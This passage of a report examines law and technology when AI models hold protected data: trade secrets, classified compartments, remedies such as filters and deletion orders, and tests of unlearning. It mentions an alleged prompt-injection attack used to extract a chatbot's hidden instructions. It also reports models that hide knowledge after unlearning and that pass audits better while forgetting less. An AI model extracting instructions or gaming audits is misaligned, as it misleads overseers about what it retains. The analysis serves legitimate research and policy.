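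If a trade secret can be extracted from someone else's model, whether it remains secret depends partly on how easily a competitor could do so. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that litigants have compared models with compiled software, whose source code can remain secret after the public has bought the program. The comparison works for a fact that nobody can extract with reasonable effort, but not for one the model outputs when prompted. In an intermediate case, a model might output forty different curing temperatures, with the secret one, 214 °C, only slightly more common than the rest. A competitor would still have to test the candidates in an oven, and much of the secret's value lies in avoiding that work.

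The competitor's method also matters. American law permits reverse engineering, and the directive permits testing a product that is available to the public, so a customer who asks an ordinary question and receives the figure may have done nothing wrong. Collecting answers on a huge scale is riskier. In *Compulife v. Newman*, anyone could get individual life insurance quotes free from a website, but the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the public availability of each quote did not make the mass collection proper, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. A competitor that sent a model millions of automated prompts to reconstruct confidential records could face the same argument. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, courts' treatment of distillation (training a model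 on another model's replies) is unsettled.

### The cases so far

No published American or European decision appears to settle whether holding a trade secret in a model's weights amounts to acquiring, using or disclosing it. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported in October 2026 that companies increasingly use trade secret suits against competitors and former employees, but these mostly concern secrets about how to build AI. In *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, which a Texas appeals court decided in September 2026, the claimed secrets included methods for labeling road data used to train self-driving trucks. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, points out that such know-how can lose its value without leaking if a new kind of model makes it unnecessary.

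In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for medical professionals, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes the allegation that Pathway used prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions, to extract trade secrets. The main target appears to have been the hidden instructions that OpenEvidence gives its model. A ruling on those instructions could clarify whether clever prompting is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, but it wouldn't decide the status of facts learned in training.

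In a newer, more relevant complaint, the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers, alleges that a competitor trained its AI tool, Lloyd, on the association's proprietary materials. According to Law360's *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*, the association also alleges that the competitor showed the public that Lloyd could provide access to those materials. Because the allegations cover Lloyd's output, a court could decide the case without ruling on a model that never reveals what it learned.

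### Inevitable disclosure

Some American courts will bar a former employee from taking a job with a competitor because of what the employee knows. LegalMatch's *Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine and Trade Secrets Lawyers* explains that, under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, the old employer argues that the employee would inevitably reveal its secrets in the new job.

The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year when Quaker hired him to work on its sports drink, Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months. The court thought he could not make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans, and it did not require PepsiCo to show that he had already disclosed anything. His lack of candor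 about the move also counted against him.

The main objection is that such an order in effect binds the employee to a noncompete agreement they never signed. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine on this ground in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a lock company's sales executive who had joined a rival. The doctrine can also penalize honest people for their experience, since after years of work it is hard to separate an employer's secrets from an employee's own skill. Congress had this concern in mind when it limited injunctions under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Although state law may allow broader orders, a court applying the Act may not stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

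No court seems to have applied the doctrine to a model, though it would fit some models well. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a model on the manufacturer's process records and then rents the same model to a rival coating company. The weights influence every answer, and the contractor can't separate what the model learned from those records from what it learned elsewhere. The objections about livelihoods don't apply, because a model has no career, and the federal limit doesn't apply either, because it concerns employment.

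But a court has less need to guess about a model than about Redmond, because an expert can test the model. The expert could ask it the rival's likely questions thousands of times and compare the answers with its answers from before fine-tuning. If the secrets never appeared and the advice was no better than before, disclosure would hardly be inevitable. The contractor could also give the rival the earlier version, which had no equivalent in Redmond's case because he could not forget what he had learned at PepsiCo.

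The argument is weaker against a general chatbot that picked up one document. It has millions of users, few of whom care about coatings, and an order against it would affect them all. The doctrine makes more sense for a specialized model that moves from one competitor to another.

### Client secrets and barriers within a firm

Professionals have a duty of secrecy because of their role, whether or not the information has commercial value. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adapted for their lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It discusses in particular "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter. If a lawyer enters one client's merger plans, the tool might later include part of them in an answer to a colleague working for another client, who might pass them on without realizing where they came from.

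The opinion therefore requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the client's case into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the lawyer has to explain the particular risks and how the tool would help. Lawyers also need to understand how the tool uses what they enter, by reading its terms or asking someone qualified. Under this approach, a lawyer breaches confidentiality when she enters the information without consent, even if the model never repeats it. The opinion is advisory, and no published disciplinary decision seems to concern a model that learned one client's secret and revealed it to another.

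The risk is greatest in firms that work for competitors or opponents. They build information barriers to stop one team from seeing another's files. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the accounting firm had worked on the prince's private litigation and then agreed to help investigate the Brunei Investment Agency, which he had once chaired. KPMG assigned different people to the new work and kept them apart from the old team. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still stopped the firm from continuing. Once a former client shows that a firm holds relevant confidential information, the firm must show that there is no real risk of disclosure, and KPMG couldn't show this with a hastily arranged barrier.

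A model fine-tuned on all of a firm's files could defeat such a barrier, since any lawyer could ask it about any client. An output filter might keep the clients' information separate, but under *Bolkiah* the firm would have to prove that the filter works. The firm would be in a much better position if it had never put the two clients' files into the same model.

These duties bind the hospital in the example but not the company that scraped the letter, so the patient's claims against the company fall mainly under privacy law.

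### Classified information and need-to-know

The US government classifies information at three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The rules are in Executive Order 13526 (official text on govinfo), which allows officials to classify information if, among other conditions, they can identify or describe the damage that unauthorized disclosure could do to national security.

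The IT Law Wiki summarizes the rules for access to classified information: people generally need to be eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. A security clearance therefore doesn't entitle anyone to read everything at its level. Agencies also divide secrets into compartments, so that one careless or disloyal employee can't reveal them all.

A model trained on every compartment of classified information would undo the separation between them. In German (2026), *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst who should not be reading reports from covert sources in China. The analyst could ask such a model for the sources' real names. Executive Order 13526 defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information (InterPARES Trust, *EO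 13526*). On a literal reading, the Iraq analyst has access if the right prompt would produce the names, even before typing it. A reliable filter might remove that opportunity for the analyst, but not for the engineers who can run the model without the filter.

The weights may also need to be classified. Officials who restate classified information or put it in a new form must carry over the source's markings. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* calls this derivative classification. The executive order that sets this rule dates from 2009 and doesn't mention model weights, but a cautious official would mark them at the level of the most highly classified training document, because nobody can certify that the weights don't contain information from it. The contractor Everforth ECS likewise writes in *Securing Sensitive AI* that models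 inherit the classification of their training data.

Mistakes would then be hard to correct. A post on a Canisius University blog describes what would happen if a secret-level model turned out to contain top secret information. The model would become top secret, and its operators would have to take it offline and begin cleaning the machines. They could delete a document that contained the information, but with a model they might have to destroy every copy of the weights.

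This problem can arise even when none of the training data is classified. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something secret. A model that worked out a submarine's patrol route from public shipping records and weather reports might therefore need protection.

### What US agencies have said about training on secrets

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on large AI models. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that acquiring a commercial model does not mean an agency has "collected" the personal information in its training data. But if the agency fine-tunes the model on information about Americans that its privacy rules cover, the rules on retention, querying and dissemination apply. These rules protect Americans'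 privacy and are separate from classification, though both may apply to the same report.

Feldman argues that the rules make no sense for weights because they assume records that an agency can find and delete. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on building their own models and buy commercial ones they can't inspect. Feldman proposes exemptions for models with verifiable privacy protections, and rules that distinguish storing information from learning from it. The practical complaint is convincing, because an agency that must delete a report after five years can't simply remove it from a model. But Feldman also writes that training leaves no stored copy of the documents in a model, which is hard to reconcile with the extraction of an entire Harry Potter novel. A rule that exempted all learning would also exempt that kind of memorization.

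In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies that their contracts must bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems.

In early 2026, a defense official described Pentagon plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks had until then been able to read such data but not learn from it. Training would take place on a copy of the model in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Its GenAI.mil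 platform, launched in December 2025, handled only unclassified work as of April 2026, German reports.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials gave details in September 2026 of early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Such tuning doesn't necessarily involve secrets. Defense Llama, an earlier model that Feldman describes, was trained on military doctrine and international humanitarian law. Public statements don't establish whether any of the newer models have classified reports in their weights. Owning the data and training at a secure site don't solve the compartment problem, because a model trained there can still learn from several compartments.

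### Keeping secrets outside the weights

The simplest solution is to keep the secrets in a document library and let the model look them up, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, a program searches only the documents that the user has permission to read and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model writes its answer from those passages. In German's account, the Iraq analyst gets the latest count of warships in the Persian Gulf, but the program finds nothing when she asks about China, because she has no access to documents about it. Secure versions often erase the questions and answers when the session ends.

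If D is the set of documents the user may read and W is the weights, the chance of a given reply is

P(reply | question, D, W).

A document outside D can't affect the reply, provided that nobody trained W on it. This protects the document better than a refusal would, because it doesn't rely on the model's behavior, but the permissions have to be correct. If someone files a report on China in the Iraq library, or a report on Iraq quotes a report on China, the model may repeat what it says about China. The system also has to check permissions before the documents reach the model. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) observes that models often use all the information available to them without recognizing who is allowed to have it.

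Retrieval has a cost, since a model that has only looked up a few passages may miss patterns that run through an entire archive. Organizations that want a model to learn from the archive can train a separate model for each compartment, or use adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves. In the common LoRA method, the adapted weights are

W′ = W + BA,

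where W is a large table of numbers from the shared model, and B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 8, B and A contain 65,536 between them, or about 0.4% as many. The developer trains B and A on one compartment's documents and leaves W unchanged.

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which has a separate adapter for each access level and selects and combines adapters when a user asks a question. Ten compartments can form 1,023 combinations, so a complete model for each combination would be impractical, but ten adapters are manageable. PermissionedLLMs, a related method, groups records that require the same credentials. The adapters remain secret, as does any combination of them while it is running.

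Other researchers put everything in one model and control what each user can get out. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to suppress unauthorized information in a shared model while keeping it fluent on permitted subjects. The method in *Permit* (2026) also adjusts the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions. Such methods could be a useful extra safeguard, but any secrets the shared model learned remain in its weights.

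| Design | Where the secret is | What someone who copies the shared weights gets | How to withdraw a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with access checks | In the library | Nothing from the library | Delete the document and its index entry |
| One adapter per compartment | In that compartment's adapter | Nothing from any compartment | Delete or retrain one adapter |
| One model trained on everything, with permission controls | In the shared weights | Potentially every compartment | Retrain the model or attempt unlearning |

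### The curing temperature

The manufacturer first has to show that 214 °C is still a secret, since the document was on the open web when the company's crawler found it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that posting a secret online doesn't necessarily end its secrecy if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors don't learn of it. A manufacturer that got the page taken down within days and warned the host would have a good argument. If the page stayed up for two years and trade forums discussed it, the temperature is no longer secret, so the manufacturer has no trade secret claim over the company's model.

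If the information is still a trade secret, the hosted, filtered model has probably not disclosed it. Whether the company acquired it unlawfully depends mostly on the website and the markings on the document. A claim that the company used the secret is weak for a general chatbot, but would be stronger if the company sold a version for process engineers.

As with the lyric, a filter for this specific figure is evidence that the company knows the model can produce it. If a complaint from the manufacturer prompted the filter, the company also knows where the figure came from, and every new product that benefits from the figure is risky.

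The manufacturer also can't ask the company to filter out 214 °C without revealing that 214 °C is the right answer. Sending a cryptographic fingerprint instead of the number would hardly help, because there are only 301 whole-number temperatures from 100 to 400 °C, and the company could compute the fingerprint of each in less than a second. The manufacturer would do better to demand a confidentiality agreement first, or to let an independent auditor hold the figure and run the tests.

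If the company published the weights, the manufacturer could lose the secret altogether. A competitor that learned the temperature from the downloaded model in good faith might be free to use it, at least until the competitor had reason to know about the leak. Once enough competitors knew the temperature, it would be general knowledge in the trade. The manufacturer would still have a claim against the company if it could prove that the company knew, or should have known, that the weights contained the secret.

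## What courts and regulators can order when a model holds protected data

If the patient, the songwriter and the manufacturer all win, damages and fines would leave the model as it is, so a court or regulator also has to decide what the company must do about the weights. It might accept a filter, or it might decide that a single letter, lyric or temperature is enough reason to make the company delete a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train.

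### Blocking the output

The mildest order requires the company to keep the protected data out of the model's replies. European privacy authorities can order a company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and courts can forbid further copyright infringement or the disclosure of a trade secret. The company can often comply within days by adding a filter, without changing the model's weights.

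In Europe a filter can also help the company process and keep the data lawfully. Companies that train on web text often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but fails if the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh the company's. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can shift this balance in the company's favor.

Article 18 of the GDPR provides a remedy that resembles suppression. A person can demand "restriction" of processing, which lets the company store her data but do almost nothing else with it. She can ask for this while the data's accuracy is in dispute, or instead of erasure if the company processed the data unlawfully. Erasure is a separate right under Article 17, so a company that only blocks the diagnosis has not erased it.

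### Correcting or erasing a record

The patient has a strong claim to erasure. Article 17 covers unlawfully processed data, and the company seems to have had no legal basis for using a leaked hospital letter. The exceptions, such as the one for freedom of expression, are unlikely to cover a private person's diagnosis. An authority can also order erasure even if she never asks for it.

The company can easily delete the letter from its stored training data, which keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the current weights. If the model is anonymous, her right to erasure covers only the stored data. Otherwise it also covers the weights, where nobody can find a record to delete. Article 17 makes no exception for erasure that is technically difficult, although an authority can consider feasibility when it decides what to order. The company would have to retrain the model or try unlearning,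 whose reliability is disputed.

The EDPB suggests letting people report memorized data along with the means of reproducing it, so that the company can confirm the problem and assess unlearning techniques. Someone who has seen the model's answer could do this, but the patient can't because the filter hides the answer. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it. Removing a page before training takes almost no work, but the patient would have to know that the company had it.

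Correction can be even harder than erasure. If the model attached the wrong disease to the patient's name, the company would have to make it give the right one however the question was phrased. Further training might correct the answer to the obvious question while the model still gave the old answer to an indirect one.

Californians also have a right to deletion, but it covers only information that a business collected directly from them. A patient who never dealt with the company probably couldn't use it to make the company delete a letter scraped from a website.

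### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

Opinion 28/2024 also covers models trained without a legal basis. When personal data remains in the weights and the developer runs the service itself, an authority's order to delete the data also stops the developer from using it in the service. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the service unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against the developer, partly because people may not expect this use of their data. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, cited in the opinion, bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

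A bank that obtains and runs the model has to justify its own processing. The EDPB expects it to check where the training data came from, including whether any came from a data breach, and whether a court or authority has already found an infringement. Riskier uses call for more thorough checks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with EU data protection law, but the declaration may not be conclusive. Filters that the bank can't circumvent may count in its favor. A bank couldn't discover a single hospital letter through checks like these, but it could ask whether the developer had excluded sites known for publishing stolen files.

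The result is different if the developer anonymizes the model before anyone deploys it. If the developer can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even though the training was unlawful. The GDPR does apply to whatever users later type into the service, but the earlier violation doesn't make processing that data unlawful.

This rule gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but it may let them keep most of what they gained by breaking the law. A company that unlawfully trained on a million medical letters could remove every patient's details and still have a model that is unusually good at medicine. The authority can still impose measures for the unlawful training, and the company's advantage depends on how severe they are.

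### Stopping reproduction and distribution

The Munich court's order against OpenAI covers the weights as well as the chatbot's replies. The published judgment in GEMA's case, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models without GEMA's consent. It separately prohibits OpenAI from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's output, even in altered form. Each breach can cost up to €250,000 or lead to up to six months' detention.

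OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages. GEMA can enforce the two prohibitions before the judgment is final if it provides security of €200,000 for each. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an online case summary, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The judgment doesn't specify how OpenAI must comply. OpenAI could get a license for the lyrics in the models, which would make the copies lawful without changing the weights. It could also try to remove the lyrics from the weights or stop using the models. It had withdrawn GPT-4 from the German chatbot in April 2025, before the ruling.

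The court's later order against Suno is more specific about location. Suno's model was on servers in Germany, close to its users. Moving it abroad would end the storage in Germany, but Suno would still be banned from offering the model to the German public. LG München I (2026) also prohibited Suno from copying the works in the United States to train a music model, though it is unclear how far a German court can control copying there.

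Privacy authorities can also stop a service. In March 2023 Italy's authority temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Such an order doesn't change the model's weights. If the company has published the weights, an order can do little more than make it stop offering the download. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases data to notify everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who downloaded it.

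### Retraining without the item

The company could remove the letter from the training data, train a new model from scratch and delete the old one. The EDPB says authorities may take retraining into account when judging whether a harsher measure is proportionate, so offering to retrain might let the company avoid an order to give up the model altogether.

Retraining removes protected data only if the company finds every copy. That is realistic for a single letter but difficult for a lyric on hundreds of websites, some of which misspell it. The new model could also learn the data if the company trains it on text that the old model wrote.

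### The FTC's orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models without having to prove what the weights contain. In an early case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum's photo app, Ever, switched on face recognition automatically for most users. It also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. The company also had to confirm the deletions in sworn statements, according to a letter from the FTC.

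The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company in this position should be able to keep models that do not contain the data. Everalbum had to delete its models. According to the JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this requirement an "important course correction" because Google and Facebook had kept their algorithms under earlier settlements of $170 million and $5 billion, respectively.

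In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW and Kurbo had collected children's data without parental permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data. The order, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), also required them to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithms on the data.

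The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any models derived "in whole or in part" from them, and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. It also had to tell other businesses that had received the material to delete it, and demand written confirmation.

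The phrase "in whole or in part" makes these orders very broad. They depend on how a company built its model, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the model memorized anyone's face. For the same reason, the company would have to delete the model even if unlearning worked perfectly. Read literally, such an order could require the company in the example to delete its entire model over one letter. But all three cases ended in settlements, and none involved a general chatbot trained on billions of pages.

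The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency had also withdrawn a 2024 order against a seller of AI writing tools, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*).

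The same month, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a maker of face recognition software. The announced terms prohibit OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but don't mention deleting any models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them.

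### Destroying infringing copies

American courts can impound allegedly infringing copies while a copyright case is pending, which preserves the evidence, and can order their destruction in the final judgment. The power to destroy also covers articles used to make copies, so it might extend to a model even if a court decided that the weights were not a copy.

*The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its works. Lemley and Cooper think courts have good reasons to refuse such requests. They also warn that removing the works from the model, which seems milder, may be impossible and could damage the model in other ways. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated book files, but it did not have to destroy its models.

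German law also allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, unless that would be disproportionate. The judgment lists GEMA's claims against OpenAI as claims for an injunction, information and damages, so the court didn't have to decide whether destroying GPT-4 would be disproportionate.

### Injunctions and destruction in trade secret cases

A court applying the Defend Trade Secrets Act can prohibit actual or threatened misappropriation and require steps to protect the secret. If exceptional circumstances make a ban unfair, it can let the company use the secret for a reasonable royalty. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive expressly lets courts order the destruction of all or part of an "electronic file containing or embodying the trade secret". A file of weights seems to qualify if an auditor can show it encodes the curing temperature. The directive also lets courts order a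 trader to remove the infringing quality from goods, which for a model might mean unlearning.

Courts must consider the harm to the parties and the public before ordering any of this. Under the directive, the company can ask to pay compensation instead if it had no reason to know about the leak when it used the secret, if the order would cause it disproportionate harm, and if money would reasonably satisfy the manufacturer, though money is a poor substitute for an order while the temperature is still secret.

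If the model controls a competitor's oven, an order against using the protected figure would also have to cover the oven settings the model outputs. The order must not reveal the figure, so the court would have to seal the part that states it.

### Weighing one item against a whole model

A data protection authority can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of a measure.

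The case for deletion is that it doesn't depend on a filter working forever and it takes away the benefit of breaking the law. If high retraining costs always protected a model from deletion, developers would have an incentive to train first and deal with complaints later. The company also chose to scrape the web without screening out medical records, so it is largely responsible for how hard they are to remove.

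But deleting a general model over one letter would take a service away from millions of people to remove a tiny part of what the model learned. It would also give each claimant enormous bargaining power, since a songwriter who could force the company to spend $100 million on retraining could demand far more than the normal license fee. Deletion is easier to justify for a face recognition model built mainly from photos the company had no right to use, or for a coating model fine-tuned on 300 stolen process documents.

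For a hosted general model, a staged order seems better. The company would filter the item immediately, remove it from the data for the next model, and delete the old weights by a fixed date. Developers replace their models often enough that this might add little to the cost of retraining. The patient would depend on the filter until the old weights were deleted, so an independent auditor should test it. The same plan would protect the patient much less if the model were open-weight and people had already downloaded it.

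### Which orders accept silence

| Order | Is a filter enough? | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item out of replies | Yes | The service doesn't disclose it |
| Erase personal data from the model | No | The data is gone from the weights |
| Stop reproducing a lyric in the model | No | The weights no longer contain a copy, or the company has a license |
| Stop using a trade secret | Sometimes | Neither replies nor automated decisions rely on it |
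| Retrain without the item | No | The new training data omits it, and the old weights are gone |
| Delete the model | No | Every copy under the company's control is gone |

Orders to erase personal data or remove a lyric are the hardest to verify, because the company keeps the model and must show that something inside it has changed. An order to delete the whole model requires no test of its contents, but outsiders still have to trust what the company says about its files. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

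## Testing whether unlearning removed the knowledge or hid it

Suppose an authority orders the company to erase the patient's diagnosis from its model's weights. The company uses unlearning instead of retraining the model, and reports that the model now gives useless answers to every question about her health. The authority has to find out whether the diagnosis is gone or the model has only stopped stating it, but the answers would look the same either way.

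### How developers edit a trained model

Most unlearning methods need a forget set, which has examples of what the model should forget, and a retain set, which has examples of what it should still do well. The developer trains the model a little further on both. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Nothing stops it from rising until the model is useless, so developers usually minimize

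−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

where α controls how much the retain set counts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a benchmark in which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's general performance. With a constraint to protect the retain set, the damage was 18%.

Negative preference optimization borrows from the training that teaches chatbots which answers people prefer. It treats each passage in the forget set as a rejected answer. Let r be the passage's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The formula that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give for the method simplifies to minimizing the average of

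(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ),

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. This quantity flattens out as r approaches zero, so the training stops pushing once a passage has become unlikely enough.

A third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for a token in the forget set, RMU minimizes

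‖h − c·u‖²,

the squared distance between h and a random direction u scaled by c. A second term keeps the activity on the retain set close to what it was. When the text turns to the forgotten subject, the later layers receive something close to noise.

All of these methods adjust the model's existing weights. Distillation after unlearning instead trains a new model, starting from random weights, to match the unlearned model's probabilities for each next token.

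The developer also has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. "Untraining" reverses the effect of particular examples, while "unlearning" in their stricter sense removes everything those examples represent. If the company puts only the hospital letter in the forget set, it is trying to untrain the letter, but the patient wants the diagnosis gone wherever the model learned it.

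### Why wrong answers prove so little

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition of removal that doesn't mention the model's answers. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, and that a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning works, nobody could tell from the finished weights which of the two worlds they came from. In symbols,

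I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

A model can fail this test even if it answers every question wrongly. If it always picks 1949 over 1948, anyone who knows it has undergone unlearning can work out that the answer is 1948.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's outputs can't establish whether unlearning removed the knowledge. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.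 A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since the outputs had matched, the difference had to lie in the weights.

### Asking the question another way

The easiest test is to rephrase the question. Deeb and Roger describe an earlier study in which just changing the question format recovered facts about Harry Potter that a model had supposedly unlearned. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", says that translated and mixed questions often work too.

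*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that unlearned models revealed more in response to indirect and reversed questions than to adversarial ones. An auditor might get no answer after asking in many languages what illness a patient has, then learn it by asking who in her village has epilepsy or whether she is allowed to drive. As with other extraction tests, failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than one correct, specific answer is that it remains.

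### Reading the internal activity of unlearned models

With access to the weights, an auditor can look for knowledge that the model doesn't express. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, did this for 398 public models that other researchers had made unlearn facts about invented authors. Their method translates activity in the middle and later layers into words and checks whether the forgotten author's name is among the ten best matches. They used only questions on which the model did not give the name. Each model's score is

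The fraction of access that remains after unlearning is (the unlearned model's access rate − the rate in a model never trained on the authors) / (the original model's rate − the rate in the never-trained model). A value of 0 means the unlearned model's access rate matches the never-trained model's, and a value of 1 means it matches the original model's.

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model never trained on it. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0. The median was zero for models unlearned with negative preference optimization and 0.88 for those unlearned with RMU.

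Models with higher scores also recovered their knowledge in fewer steps of further training, so the measure does reflect a property of the model as a whole. But when Song and colleagues tried to predict which individual facts would return, their main measure scored 0.504, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. An authority could use such an audit to reject the company's method, but not to certify that this patient's diagnosis is gone.

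The company also shouldn't train its model to pass the audit. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for high audit scores to the unlearning objective, the score improved, falling from 0.67 to 0.55, but the models forgot less: the share of facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%. This is a good reason for an authority to have someone other than the company choose the test.

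A different kind of internal test seems less likely to mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) transplant internal activity between models to measure how much of the forgotten knowledge each layer still carries. They compared 20 ways of evaluating unlearning on 150 models, and theirs was the most faithful and robust. In Song and colleagues' experiment, this measure hardly changed when hiding the knowledge improved the penalized score. Models that did well on it also recovered very little of the knowledge in further training.

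### Reduced precision

Companies often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization, and Zhang and colleagues found that it can undo unlearning by accident. With N bits per weight, the rounded value of a weight w is

Q(w) = Δ × Round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. Say the largest weight is 1, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.300 to 0.290. At 4 bits the step Δ is 0.125, and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits Δ is about 0.008, and the two values stay distinct.

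Unlearning usually makes small changes like this, because larger ones damage the rest of the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Zhang and colleagues note that common benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. They tested six variants of gradient ascent and negative preference optimization on news articles and the Harry Potter books. At full precision, models unlearned with the variants that protected general performance retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that average to 83%. In one case on the Harry Potter books, rounding raised the share retained from 13% to about 89%.

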